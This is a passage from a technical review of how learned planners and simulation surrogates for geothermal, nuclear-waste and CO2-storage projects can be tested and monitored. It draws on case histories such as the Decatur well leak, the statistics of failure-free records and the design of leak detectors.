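*Efficient Geothermal Well-Control Optimization via Diffusion-Surrogate Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes a policy trained to run a simulated geothermal field for 12,000 days, about 33 years. The policy sets the rates of four injection wells every 600 days, while five other wells bring up hot water.

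Dai and colleagues first simulated 512 complete projects in a physics simulator and used the results to train a surrogate, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a map of temperature or pressure remains. A separate network predicts the profit from each stage. They trained the policy using these networks, then scored it in the original simulator.

| Method | Value by day 3,000 | Value by day 12,000 |
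|---|---|---|
| Policy trained in the simulator | 1.82 | 2.17 |
| Policy trained on the surrogate | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| Best conventional search | 0.73 | 1.94 |

The values are profits on a relative scale. Training on the surrogate reduced profit by about 8% but needed much less computing, and the resulting policy still beat the best conventional search by 4%. The surrogate is therefore a decent way to save computing time.

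The reward contains no earthquakes. In each stage it is

value of the heat − cost of injecting water − cost of producing water

The reward has no penalty for earthquakes, and there is no stated limit on the pressure at a fault. The simulator calculates the flow of water and heat but not the stress on faults, so no plan can cause an earthquake in it. A penalty would have no effect unless the simulator also calculated that stress.

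The learned policies extract heat rapidly early in the project. The one trained in the simulator earns 84% of its total value in the first quarter, compared with 38% for the conventional search. If it does this by injecting at high rates at the start, it puts the most stress on the faults when the operator knows least about them.

The 600-day steps are far too long for managing earthquakes, since the damaging earthquake at Basel came about a week after injection started. A traffic-light rule could override the policy between steps, but it would handle late earthquakes no better than the one at Castor did. The policy also takes complete maps of temperature and pressure as input, which no operator has.

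A safer version would limit both the pressure at known faults and the forecast chance of a damaging earthquake, including after the well is shut in. The forecast could not rely on total injected volume alone, because a geothermal plant pumps out much of the water it puts in. Field trials of a learned controller that manages earthquake risk are hard to find.

### Assessing a repository for up to a million years

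A performance assessment for a nuclear waste repository uses simulation to estimate how much radioactive material could reach people, and when. The assessment covers 10,000 years for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a New Mexico repository for military plutonium waste, and up to a million years for some spent fuel repositories.

The periods are long because some of the waste decays slowly. About 6% of the plutonium-239 in spent fuel remains after 100,000 years. Iodine-129 has a half-life of about 16 million years, so 96% of it remains after a million years. It also moves easily with groundwater, so safety depends on its slow release and dilution.

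An assessment usually follows these steps:

1. Engineers list everything that could affect the repository, such as corrosion, earthquakes, ice ages and future drilling.
2. They combine these into scenarios and estimate how likely each one is.
3. They link models of the canister, the fuel, the surrounding clay, the groundwater and the ways that people could take in radioactive material.
4. They run the linked models hundreds or thousands of times with different values for the uncertain quantities.
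5. They compare the resulting doses with a safety limit and work out which uncertainties matter most.

The average dose in year *t* is

D(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ × Dᵢ(t)

where *pᵢ* is the probability of scenario *i* and *Dᵢ(t)* is the average dose over all the runs of that scenario. A scenario that nobody listed contributes nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. This is the same model misspecification that affects a planner's belief.

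### What surrogates do in an assessment

Surrogates make step 4 faster. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, for example, have trained neural networks to imitate a slow chemical model of how spent fuel dissolves, so that a simulation of the whole repository can include that chemistry.

Surrogate models are also useful for sensitivity analysis. A common method divides the variation in the dose among the uncertain inputs, and needs *N*(*k* + 2) runs for *k* inputs, where *N* is often around 1,000. With 20 inputs, that is 22,000 runs, which would take two and a half years at an hour each, run one after another. Engineers can instead train a surrogate on a few hundred runs of the full model and use it for the analysis. They can then use the results to decide what to measure next, such as the corrosion rate or the flow through a particular set of fractures.

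Repository layout is the use closest to planning. Spent fuel gives off heat, and Swedish and Finnish designs keep the surrounding clay below 100 °C. Packing the canisters closer together requires less tunnelling but makes the clay hotter. Planners can use a surrogate to test many spacings quickly. Heat spreads smoothly through rock, so its spread is much easier to approximate than the movement of a contaminant along a few fractures.

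A surrogate's errors can do the most damage in rare bad cases. Suppose 99 runs in 100 give a dose of 1 unit, and the remaining run, with an early canister failure next to a fast fracture, gives 1,000. The true average is 11. A surrogate that is right in the 99 ordinary cases but smooths the peak down to 100 gives an average of 2. A training set of 100 runs also has a 37% chance of containing no bad case. Accuracy on typical runs is therefore a poor test. Engineers can add early failures and fast pathways to the training set, then use the full models to rerun the cases with the highest predicted doses.

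### Deciding without seeing the outcome

Repository programmes break the decision into stages because nobody can wait to see how a repository performs over its full lifetime. Finland's Onkalo repository began as an underground research site, which let its builders study the rock before placing waste in it. The Finnish and Swedish designs also let engineers reject individual canister positions if tunnelling reveals a large fracture. This process resembles a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), since each new stretch of tunnel both advances construction and provides information about the rock.

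French law requires the repository to remain reversible for at least 100 years, so that the waste can be retrieved. This is useful if a warning comes while the tunnels are accessible, but most of the feared failures would come much later. Keeping the tunnels open also has drawbacks, because it lets in air and depends on people staying to maintain them.

Underground laboratories provide data on parts of the system. At Grimsel in Switzerland, researchers surrounded two electric heaters the size of waste canisters with clay. They dug up one after five years and the other after 18 to see how the clay had changed. The experiment is a good test of a model's predictions for the first two decades. For much longer periods, engineers look to natural analogues, such as ancient ore deposits.

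In February 2014, a waste drum at WIPP burst after nitrate salts reacted with an organic absorbent. The release contaminated the tunnels, and the site did not resume disposal for almost three years. The failure came 15 years after the site opened and had nothing to do with how the rock salt would behave over 10,000 years. It is a reason to include packing and handling errors in the scenarios, as well as slow geological processes.

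### How much a planner could learn from each problem

Fluid injection gives a planner useful feedback, though mostly about small earthquakes. The error in an estimate of *b* is roughly *b* divided by the square root of the number of earthquakes. Basel has produced more than 200 earthquakes of magnitude 0.9 or above, which would be enough to estimate a *b*-value of 1 to within about 0.07. When extrapolated to magnitude 5.5, that error makes the expected number of such earthquakes uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. With only 20 earthquakes, the factor would be about 11.

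That is enough to revise a risk estimate within days, but doing so assumes that large earthquakes follow the same pattern as small ones. An unmapped fault can make that assumption false, as may have happened at Pohang. A planner also can't learn from large earthquakes by trial and error. Schultz and colleagues collected only about 80 sequences, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs thousands of runs, so a planner would still have to train mainly in simulation.

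A repository gives almost no feedback on long-term safety. Suppose inspectors could check 1,000 canisters after 50 years and found them all intact. At 95% confidence, this would show only that the yearly chance of failure is below about one in 17,000 per canister. At that limit, more than 99% of the canisters would fail within 100,000 years. The evidence for long-term safety is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because corrosion can take thousands of years to get through a canister wall and the yearly chance of failure may rise with age.

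Layout is the exception because early measurements can improve it. Engineers can see whether a position has a large fracture as soon as they dig the tunnel, and in the Swedish and Finnish designs the clay should reach its highest temperature within a few decades. A learned planner could use those measurements to choose positions and spacing for later canisters, but they would be of very little use for predicting the dose in year 100,000.

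## Testing a planner when real failures are few

Companies have injected carbon dioxide into deep rock for storage since 1996, so the designers of a carbon storage planner have some real outcomes to test it against. The record is short and contains few failures, but it shows what kinds of surprise a planner would have to handle.

### Four projects that departed from the plan

The Sleipner project in the Norwegian North Sea injects carbon dioxide into a thick sand beneath a shale caprock. Its engineers expected the gas to rise and spread under the caprock. A repeat seismic survey in 1999, three years after injection began, showed that gas had already climbed through a stack of thin mudstone layers to the top of the sand. The engineers had seen those layers in well logs but did not know how easily gas would pass through them. They could reproduce the survey results by changing values in the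 kind of model they already had. Later surveys have found no leak.

At Snøhvit, in the Barents Sea, engineers expected the first sandstone to take carbon dioxide for decades. Injection began in 2008, and the pressure in the well soon rose faster than planned because the sandstone was less well connected than they had assumed. By 2011 the pressure was close to the fracturing limit, and the operator moved injection to another formation. A flow model can represent poorly connected rock, so the error was in the values the engineers chose.

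Gorgon, a carbon storage project in Western Australia, was designed to inject up to four million tonnes of CO2 a year. It started about three years late, in 2019, and did not reach that rate in its first five years. Sand clogged the system that pumps out brine to relieve pressure, so the operator had to inject more slowly. The operator noticed the problem quickly because the equipment stopped working properly, but models of flow through rock do not normally include sand blocking the wells.

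The In Salah project in Algeria injected almost four million tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2004 and 2011. The operator relied on the caprock staying intact. Hovorka (2022), in *Developing a Robust Commercial Demonstration and Deployment Track Record for Geologic Sequestration*, reports that the operator inadvertently injected for a time at a pressure high enough to open known fractures in the lower caprock. Satellites recorded the ground rising by a few millimetres a year, but analysts took several years to link the pattern of uplift to the fractures. Monitoring detected no loss to an aquifer or the air. A simulator that calculates stress in the rock as well as flow could have predicted that the fractures would open, but one that tracks only flow could not, because it does not model fractures opening.

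### The leak at Decatur

Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), a food-processing company, injects carbon dioxide from its ethanol plant in Decatur, Illinois, into sandstone about two kilometres down. EPA's *Area of Review and Corrective Action Plan* (2016) describes the simulation used for the permit for ADM's second injection well. The simulation divided the rock into more than three million cells and covered the period up to 50 years after injection. Its results closely matched the pressures that ADM had measured at five depths during an earlier pilot. The area that the gas or its pressure might affect contained 1,065 wells, but only four went through the caprock, and all four belonged to the project. The plan required no well repairs before injection.

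The leak came through one of those four, a monitoring well called VW#2. Brine saturated with carbon dioxide corroded holes in the steel tubing. Fluid rose inside the tubing and flowed out through openings that ADM had made above the caprock to take samples. ADM's *Description of Required Actions Identified and Completed for VW#1 and VW#2* (2025) estimates that 2,670 to 3,940 tonnes of carbon dioxide and roughly 3,000 to 6,200 cubic metres of brine escaped between January 2022 and November 2023.

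*Response to August 14, 2024 Notice* (Murawski, 2024), a letter from an ADM lawyer to the regulator, gives the timeline. One of the well's gauges began to malfunction in September 2020, and all of them were malfunctioning by January 2022. In October 2023, workers trying to restore the well pulled up its equipment and found the corrosion, and the company then plugged the well. In March 2024, samples confirmed that injected fluid was above the caprock. By ADM's dates, the leak lasted 22 months and ended about four months before anyone confirmed it.

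A 2022 log of the well had already shown an average carbon dioxide saturation of 21% above the caprock. ADM says its staff initially believed that the fluid had stayed in the injection zone. EPA's inspectors wrote that samples from as early as 2020 and 2021 looked contaminated, but ADM says that only later samples were affected.

The simulation could not have produced this leak, because its upper boundary was closed to flow. But people had considered the possibility, since the permit's emergency plan already contained steps for a well integrity failure, according to EPA's *Administrative Order on Consent* (2024).

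While VW#2 was out of use, ADM relied on the other deep monitoring well, VW#1. *ADM pauses Illinois carbon injection as it probes second leak* (Anchondo, 2024) reported that a noise survey then detected possible brine movement at a monitoring well. ADM later confirmed that less than 43 cubic metres of brine had leaked through VW#1, probably because sliding valves had not sealed. Two of the four wells through the caprock, both meant for detecting leaks, had therefore let fluid past it. ADM resumed injection in August 2025 (ADM, 2025).

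ADM intends to leave the escaped fluid from VW#2 where it is. It estimates that pumping for three years would recover only about half of the gas, and almost all of that would end up in the air. ADM (2026) reports no sign of further movement, and EPA says the event did not jeopardize public health. The forecast that the fluid will barely move for 100 years comes from ADM's own modelling, so an independent check would be useful.

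A count of zero failures is reliable only if any failures would have been detected. In July 2022, Hovorka wrote that current projects had not leaked carbon dioxide to shallow zones, groundwater or the surface. ADM estimates that a leak at Decatur was already six months old by then, and Hovorka's list of successful projects described the site as intensely monitored. The statement may still be true, since the leaked fluid entered rock about 500 metres below the lowest drinking-water aquifer.

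### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a planner's true failure rate is *p* and its trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Corso and colleagues' safest planner had no leaks in ten simulated reservoirs, which is consistent with a true leak rate of up to 26%. The two-sided version of the calculation gives the range of about 1.6% to 11% already quoted for ConstrainedZero.

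The useful measure for a storage site is its failure rate per year. At one failure per 10,000 site-years, a site has about a 1% chance of failing in a century. Showing that the rate is below this takes about 30,000 site-years without a failure, such as 100 sites observed for 300 years each. If one failure occurred, it would take about 47,000 site-years.

Forty sites that each ran for 20 years without a failure would supply only 800 site-years of evidence. That would put an upper limit of 0.37% on the yearly failure rate, which still allows a 31% chance of failure at each site over a century. Hovorka concludes that existing experience is enough to assure the success of large storage projects. The storage record alone can't support that conclusion, so it has to rest on the physics of trapping and on experience from other industries, which Hovorka also cites.

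Even these figures are too generous, because they count every year equally. If a leak takes decades to reach an instrument, the early years of a project reveal very little about whether it will leak. Let F(t) be the share of all eventual leaks that would have shown up within *t* years. A site watched for *t* years then counts as only F(t) of a trial, and the upper bound on the share of sites that will ever leak is roughly

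3 / (F(t₁) + F(t₂) + … + F(tₙ))

The table applies the exact version to 40 sites with no observed leaks. It assumes that leaks take 100 years on average to show, with the same chance of showing each year.

| Years each site has been watched | Share of eventual leaks that would have shown | Share of sites that could still leak eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Up to 76% |
| 30 | 26% | Up to 28% |
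| 100 | 63% | Up to 11% |

Ignoring the delay would mean treating the 40 sites as 40 complete trials, which would put the limit at 7% even after only ten years. If no leak could appear before year 50, 30 years without one would be no evidence that the sites won't leak, however many sites there were.

Imperfect monitoring has a similar effect. If instruments catch only half of all leaks, each site provides half as much evidence. The years when VW#2's gauges were broken should not count as leak-free, although anyone tallying incidents in 2022 would have counted them that way.

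The trials also have to be independent. Murawski's letter describes VW#1 and VW#2 as sharing a novel design for sampling several depths through one well, so experience with one was not fully separate from experience with the other. A learned planner makes this problem worse. If its training introduced an error about one type of fault, it will repeat that error wherever that type occurs, so a hundred such sites might provide little more evidence than one.

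Comparing a planner with human engineers takes even more data. If engineers' plans failed at 2% of sites and the planner's at 1%, a standard trial would need about 2,300 sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No storage programme will run such a trial, so testers need other evidence.

### Making failures in a simulator

Simulations can produce as many failures as a tester wants, but ordinary random sampling finds rare ones slowly. Estimating a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure to within about 10% takes roughly a million runs. At Han and Durlofsky's 13 minutes per run, that would take 25 years if the runs were done one after another.

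Importance sampling saves time by deliberately drawing dangerous cases more often, then correcting for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of a set of rock properties *x*, and g(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. The estimated chance of failure from *N* runs is

(1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

where the sum includes only the runs that failed. A case that the tester drew 1,000 times too often counts for one-thousandth of a failure.

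Suppose a fault leaks only if its permeability, on a logarithmic scale, is more than 3.72 standard deviations above average. If the values follow a normal curve, the chance of this is 1 in 10,000. If the tester centres the draws on the threshold instead of the average, the fault leaks in half of the runs. About 420 runs then give the same accuracy as a million runs centred on the average, and they take four days.

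Another method, called splitting, approaches the failure in stages. The tester might run 1,000 simulations and keep the 10% in which gas gets closest to an old well. The tester then makes small changes to those cases to produce 1,000 new ones, and again keeps the closest 10%. If the gas reaches the well in 10% of the cases at the fourth stage, the estimated chance of failure is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and the estimate takes only about 4,000 runs. Splitting is useful when nobody knows in advance which combination of rock properties is dangerous.

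The tester has to let the planner make its own decisions in every run, since its choices may cause or prevent a leak. The search for failures should also cover the measurements the planner receives, because a series of misleading readings might lead it to keep injecting into a reservoir it would normally have abandoned.

Both methods can give a precise answer that is wrong. In the fault example, if the true standard deviation is 20% larger than assumed, the chance of a leak is about ten times higher. Engineers rarely have enough data to rule out an error that small in the extreme values of a rock property. A search can also find one route to failure and miss another. For example, a tester who keeps the runs in which gas gets closest to a well may discard runs that were about to leak through a fault.

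### Evidence from nature, staged leaks and other industries

Natural deposits of gas are the only direct evidence about very long periods. Bravo Dome in New Mexico has held carbon dioxide for more than a million years, so a good caprock can work for far longer than a storage project needs. But surviving deposits can't be used to estimate how often caprocks work. If 1,000 natural traps once filled with gas and 900 have since leaked empty, a geologist who studies the 100 that still contain gas will see none of the 900 failures.

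Natural traps also filled slowly, without the high pressure around an injection well, and nobody had drilled through them. They provide good evidence about slow seepage through intact rock but almost none about corroding steel, which caused the larger leak at Decatur.

In a controlled release, researchers let out a known amount of gas to see what happens and whether their instruments detect it. Hovorka lists 12 such experiments, in soil, aquifers and the seabed, and concludes that the effects are generally subtle but detectable if the right tools are close enough to the leak. These experiments can help estimate what share of leaks a monitoring system would catch, which is needed to interpret a record with no detected leaks. They can't show how often leaks occur, because the researchers cause them. Most are also small and shallow, and the team knows when and where to look.

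Pooling data across sites gives a larger sample. Hovorka draws on thousands of wells that inject wastewater, store natural gas or use carbon dioxide to push out oil, and finds that most major leaks, and many minor ones, are failures to control a well. That is a good reason to concentrate a planner's tests on wells. But the records are scattered among agencies, and some lack detail and do not follow a common standard. An oil-field database might never have recorded a leak like Decatur's, which stayed about 1,500 metres underground.

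Pooling can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose 200 older sites had two failures and ten new ones have had none. The new sites' record alone is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, but pooling them with the older sites lowers that limit to about 3%. Almost all of that reduction comes from assuming that the new sites resemble the old ones. If they are deeper or run at higher pressure, the pooled estimate will be wrong despite its precision.

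Expert judgement can cover failures that have no data and no simulator. In a structured exercise, each expert gives a range for several quantities, including some whose true values only the organizer knows. The organizer then gives more weight to experts whose ranges contained those values about as often as their stated confidence implies. This is better than asking a committee for its best guess. However, the known values are usually for things somebody has already measured, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at predicting a leak 300 years from now.

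Experts can also be too optimistic as a group, as they seem to have been in the leakage model by Alcalde and colleagues. Their lists of possible failures are probably more useful than their estimates of how likely each failure is. A well engineer could have named corroded tubing as a risk without knowing its probability.

### Errors that more simulations cannot reveal

A model can contain the wrong values or be the wrong kind of model, and these errors call for different tests. At Snøhvit, the engineers had the right kind of model but the wrong values. Running it with a wide enough range of values would have shown that the pressure might rise quickly. More simulations help to find this kind of error within the model.

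The Decatur model was misspecified: its upper boundary was closed, so no choice of rock properties would have sent gas through it. Even a million runs would have shown only safe storage, and importance sampling would have found no failures. The error at In Salah could have been of either kind, depending on whether its engineers used a simulator that allowed fractures to open.

A close match to past data is weak evidence that a model is correctly specified. The Decatur model reproduced measured pressures well, but those measurements tested how it handled flow within the sandstone and not the steel tubing, which was still intact, as far as anyone knows.

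A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *m* be the chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall chance of a leak is

(1 − m) × (chance if the model is adequate) + m × (chance if it is not)

Suppose simulations put the chance of a leak at 0.01% if the model is adequate. If there is a 5% chance that the model is inadequate, and a 10% chance of a leak in that case, the total chance of a leak is 0.51%. That is about 50 times the simulated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is inadequate. More runs would make the 0.01% more precise but barely change the total.

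Nobody can measure *m* accurately, so the 0.51% is only as accurate as the guesses it relies on. But a designer who reports only the simulated figure is in effect assuming that *m* is zero, which is hard to justify after Gorgon and Decatur. The best way to reduce *m* is for testers to go through emergency plans, maintenance records and accident reports from other sites, and check whether the simulator could produce each failure they find.

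### Four tests, in order

Since nobody can observe the true long-term outcome, Menke and colleagues recommend blind prediction, stress tests and checks on conditions unlike the training data. It is sensible to start with tests that can do no harm and bring the planner close to real decisions only at the end. A planner that fails any test should go back to its designers, then restart from the first test.

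The first test is to predict later measurements blind. The designers freeze the planner and its model, then give an outside party sealed forecasts of the next pressures and surveys, with a 90% range for each. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about nine in ten ranges will contain the measured value. With 20 independent measurements, well-calibrated ranges would contain 14 or fewer of the values only about 1% of the time, so a score that low is strong evidence of overconfidence. Old data from a site such as Sleipner can be used for practice, but many modellers already know what happened there.

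*The FluidFlower International Benchmark Study* (Flemisch, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2023) shows how strict such a test can be. Experimenters in Bergen injected carbon dioxide for five hours into a laboratory tank containing six types of sand and three fault-like structures, then tracked it until five days after the start. They repeated the experiment five times. Nine groups of forecasters had three months and could not contact each other or the experimenters directly. A coordinating team passed on any questions.

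Most groups forecast a similar plume beneath the lower barrier after one day, but two forecast almost no free gas in the tank. Flemisch and colleagues trace one of these two forecasts to the formula the group chose for capillary pressure, which controls how gas enters small pores. Because all the groups had the same information, much of the disagreement came from the modellers' choices. A real site would add uncertainty about the rock.

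Blind prediction tests only what instruments can measure within a few years. The second test therefore runs the planner's advice over the full post-injection period, in a simulator the planner has never used. If a plan is safe in the training simulator but leaks in the other, its safety may depend on a quirk of the software. This test can catch problems like the one in Chen and colleagues' brine-pumping plan, which made money in the surrogate but lost money in the full simulator.

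The second simulator should model different physics from the first. In the FluidFlower study, seven of the nine groups used the same general method to divide up space, and eight used the same method for stepping through time. Programs that similar can easily share an error. For a planner trained on a flow model, a simulator that also calculates rock stress or flow inside wells would be a much better check than another flow model.

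For the third test, a separate team builds sites with geological features that the planner's belief cannot represent, such as an unmapped well through the caprock, a fault that opens under pressure, or a sandstone that ends a kilometre sooner than the map shows. The planner gets no retraining and no hint about what has changed. This makes the test much harder than Fotias and Gaganis's, in which the program could practise on the altered reservoir first.

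A planner cannot diagnose a failure that is missing from its model. The test should instead check whether the planner recognizes that the readings fit none of the sites it considers possible, then slows injection and calls for an engineer. Testers can measure how much gas escapes before the planner responds, and compare that with how much escapes under a simple rule, such as stopping when pressure leaves its expected range. They also need to include ordinary sites, because otherwise a planner that stops injection at every site would pass.

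Testers could base a simulation on Decatur. The gauges in a monitoring well would fail one after another over 16 months, then fluid samples would look odd and a log would show gas above the caprock. A planner that treats missing readings as normal would keep injecting. One that attributes the odd samples to contamination would repeat the mistake people apparently made at the real site.

The last test takes place at a working site. The planner receives the same data as the engineers and records its advice before they decide, but nobody follows it. The engineers should not see the advice until they have decided, since it might influence them. Reviewers later examine every case where the planner and the engineers disagreed. This shows whether the planner can handle late, missing and contradictory data, and whether its advice is ever plainly dangerous. It can't show what would have happened if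 the operator had followed the advice.

The number of decisions is also small. At one decision every two years, as in Fotias and Gaganis's planner, ten sites would produce 50 decisions in a decade. If reviewers found no dangerous recommendations among them, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% per decision. A project with 20 decisions could then have up to a 70% chance of at least one dangerous recommendation, so engineers would still have to review every recommendation before acting on it.

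## Monitoring the site and acting on a warning

An operator can respond to a leak only after an instrument detects it. Instruments close to the reservoir can give the earliest warning, but they either cover a small area or miss small leaks. Instruments at the surface are cheaper and often more sensitive, but gas that reaches them has already passed every barrier.

### How small a leak each method detects, and how late

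Pressure gauges react fastest. Operators put some of them in the first porous layer above the caprock, where the pressure should hardly change unless fluid enters. Suppose that layer is 20 metres thick and has a permeability of 100 millidarcies, which is ordinary for sandstone. A leak of 10 cubic metres of brine a day would raise the pressure 500 metres away by roughly 9 kilopascals within a month, which a good gauge can measure. A leak a tenth as large would raise it a tenth as much, and slow drift in the gauge could hide the change.

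Pressure can also rise for harmless reasons. *Risk Management and Monitoring Networks Combined Meeting Report* (Clarke, Neades and Dixon, 2026) describes a case in which modellers tried to attribute a pressure rise above a storage zone to a leaking fault, and concluded that this explanation was highly unlikely.

Repeated seismic surveys cover the whole site, but a leak has to be large before it shows up. Wang, Dilmore and colleagues, in *Evaluating probability of containment effectiveness at a GCS site*, put the limit at 10,000 tonnes for gas about a kilometre down at the proposed FutureGen 2.0 site in Illinois. (The lead author is Zan Wang, not the Yizheng Wang of the well-placement study.) The figure comes from modelling and assumes closely spaced sensors and little noise. With leak rates from Lackey, Wolterbeek and colleagues (2026), in *A decade of progress in understanding and managing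 legacy well integrity*, a leak would take this long to reach it:

| Type of leak | Tonnes a day | Time to reach 10,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Hairline gap beside the well cement, low estimate | 0.003 | 9,100 years |
| Hairline gap beside the well cement, high estimate | 1.4 | 20 years |
| Well blowout | More than 3,000 | About 3 days |

The wait for the next survey adds to the delay. The larger Decatur leak, at under 4,000 tonnes, would have stayed below this limit.

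Groundwater samples test what people most want to protect, but they reveal a leak late. The fluid must first climb through hundreds of metres of rock, and the affected water must then reach a sampling well. Water moving at 50 metres a year takes two years to travel 100 metres. Deep, salty aquifers are even harder to monitor. For one Illinois project, Clarke and colleagues report that a brine leak into the lowest protected aquifer would be very difficult to detect.

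Soil sensors can respond within hours once gas is near the surface, provided they are in the right place. In 2024, researchers at Otway in Australia injected 16 tonnes of carbon dioxide beside a fault, about 70 metres down, over eight days. Soil-gas measurements detected it on the first day around cracks in the ground. The gas travelled mainly through a permeable area away from the fault, so a line of sensors along the fault might have missed it.

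Blackford and Alendal (2024), in *Environmental MMV for offshore storage*, consider offshore leaks of about a tonne a day or less hard to detect, though currents would dilute them so quickly that they would do very little harm. They recommend acoustic sensors to detect bubbles and chemical sensors to detect dissolved gas. The two complement each other because carbon dioxide bubbles dissolve within metres of the seabed. Thomas (2026), in *Reflections from the Carbon Storage MMV Technology Showcase at EAGE 2026*, reports that chemical sensors can detect a release with no visible bubbles.

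The Sleipner and Northern Lights projects investigate any seabed leak above 50 kilograms per square metre a day. Lackey and colleagues calculate that a single well leaking at this threshold would release just under 20 tonnes a year, about a twentieth of the rate that Blackford and Alendal call hard to detect. Since a storage site may also cover 100 square kilometres, the threshold is useful mainly where there is already a sensor next to the leak.

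### Detectors trained on staged and simulated leaks

Machine learning works best where there are many real examples. Small earthquakes are common, and Clarke and colleagues report that seabed fibre-optic cables detected about three times as many as conventional systems did, and that machine learning reduced the false detections. Leaks, however, are so rare that researchers have to stage or simulate them.

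Sahar Bakhshian, now at Rice University, staged leaks at a field laboratory of the University of Texas at Austin. The Gulf Coast Carbon Center's *Long-term Surveillance of Plugged and Abandoned Wells* describes the set-up. The team dug a pit 1.8 metres square and 1.5 metres deep, stood a metal well casing in the middle and packed coarse sand around it. They buried four sensors above the release point to measure soil moisture, temperature and electrical conductivity. After three days of background readings, they released hot water, carbon dioxide or both five times over seven months.

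Soil conductivity was the most sensitive sign. It jumped quickly in every release, then levelled off and slowly fell. The gas dissolves in soil water to form carbonic acid, and the resulting ions carry current. The size of the jump depended on how wet the soil already was, which complicates setting a fixed alarm level.

Five releases are too few to train a neural network, so the University of Texas at Austin's *Long-term Surveillance of Plugged and Abandoned Wells* also used artificial data. One network learned to predict soil moisture and conductivity while obeying the Richards equation, which describes how water moves through partly dry soil. It then generated readings for other leak rates and weather conditions. A second network used these to estimate the probability that a reading is abnormal. Unusual natural conditions also count as abnormal, so a high probability is a reason to investigate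 but is not the probability of a leak.

Conductivity rose in all five releases, but that is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55%. The trial also provides very little evidence about false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once every 20 years, a team would need about 60 site-years without one. The method could still be useful, because checking a suspicious reading costs far less than re-entering an old well. It can't help with an unmapped well, or with gas that leaves the well hundreds of metres down.

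Simulated leaks are much easier to collect. In *Machine-learning assisted assessment of CO₂ leakage through adjacent wells*, Sanchez Ismodes, Afrireksa and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,000 simulations of a storage site with a second well nearby, varying the rock properties, the distance between the wells and the damage to the second well. Neural networks predicted the amounts of CO₂ stored and leaked with an R² of about 0.99, and another model sorted the cases into low, high and extreme leakage. The distance between the wells affected leakage most, followed by reservoir permeability and damage to the second well. Caprock permeability had much less effect.

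This tool is for choosing sites and well positions, not for detecting a leak in progress. Its R² measures agreement with the simulator that supplied the training data. Its ranking of causes depends on the range the researchers chose for each factor, since a factor that varies little in the simulations will seem unimportant.

Models trained on records from real wells do much worse. Lackey and colleagues report that the best ones correctly predict whether a well has an integrity problem for only 60–80% of wells. Well location was the most important input in several of these models, so they probably won't work in a region that supplied no training data. Regulators' databases show problems in roughly 0.5–15% of wells, so a program that labeled every well in them sound would be right at least 85% of the time. The number of bad wells a model finds and the number of good ones it wrongly flags are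 therefore more useful than its overall accuracy.

Staged leaks also start suddenly at a known time, whereas a real leak may grow so slowly that its signal looks like a seasonal change. *A New Method for Monitoring System for Methane Detection* (2026) reports intermittent methane emissions at an abandoned well, which a single visit could easily miss. In British Columbia, stunted crops revealed a slow methane leak from a well that its operator had plugged in 2007 under the rules of the time. Microbes in the soil there turn methane into carbon dioxide, and the same process at a storage site could set off a detector meant for leaks of stored gas.

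There is little evidence yet that these detectors work on real leaks. One good test would run a detector on several years of readings from sites not used to develop it, with artificial leaks of different sizes added at times known only to the testers. The years without added leaks would give a realistic false-alarm rate, although the leaks would still be artificial.

### Why most alarms are false

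Suppose 1% of site-years have a leak, and a detector catches 90% of leaks but also wrongly flags 5% of sound site-years. Over 10,000 site-years, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 90 | 10 |
| No leak | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 15% and a year without an alarm lowers it to 0.1%. But a 15% chance of a leak justifies a prompt check rather than an expensive repair.

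The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common leaks are. If only one site-year in 10,000 had a leak, about one alarm in 560 would be real. Each site would still have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in 40 years. After a few false alarms, staff may stop taking them seriously.

Accuracy per reading can make a detector look much better than it is. A sensor that takes hourly readings produces 8,760 a year, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises about 88 false alarms a year. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one reading in 170,000, if errors are independent. In practice errors cluster, for example after heavy rain, so designers should report false alarms per year.

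A second test helps a lot if its errors have different causes from those of the first. With the same error rates, a second, independent alarm would raise the estimated probability of a leak from 15% to 77%. A second soil sensor that reacts to the same rainstorm as the first would add almost nothing.

The best second test is to find where the gas came from. At Tomakomai in Japan, high carbon dioxide readings after injection began led to an investigation, which found them to be within the natural range. Gulf Coast Carbon Center's *CO₂ Storage* uses the case to argue for comparing gases instead of setting a limit on one. Soil microbes use up oxygen as they produce carbon dioxide, so soil air with 5% carbon dioxide should contain about 16% oxygen instead of the usual 21%. If it contains about 20%, the carbon dioxide probably came from somewhere else. Blackford and Alendal describe a similar comparison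 for seawater. Operators can also add a chemical tracer to the gas before injecting it.

### Updating the probability of containment

After a warning, the operator should revise the estimated probability that the store is holding, by an amount that depends on the instrument and on the earlier estimate. Wang, Dilmore and colleagues show how to do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which new evidence about one updates the probabilities of the others.

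They simulated 10,000 possible leak histories for 22 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, covering 20 years of injection and 50 years afterwards. Gas could escape only through the injection well or one other well. They then counted how often the store met each of three standards, using two definitions of its upper boundary:

| Leakage allowed | Boundary includes three layers above the caprock | Boundary includes one |
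|---|---|---|
| 22,000 tonnes (0.1%) | 100% | 97.5% |
| 2,200 tonnes (0.01%) | 94% | 5.3% |
| 220 tonnes (0.001%) | 20% | 0% |

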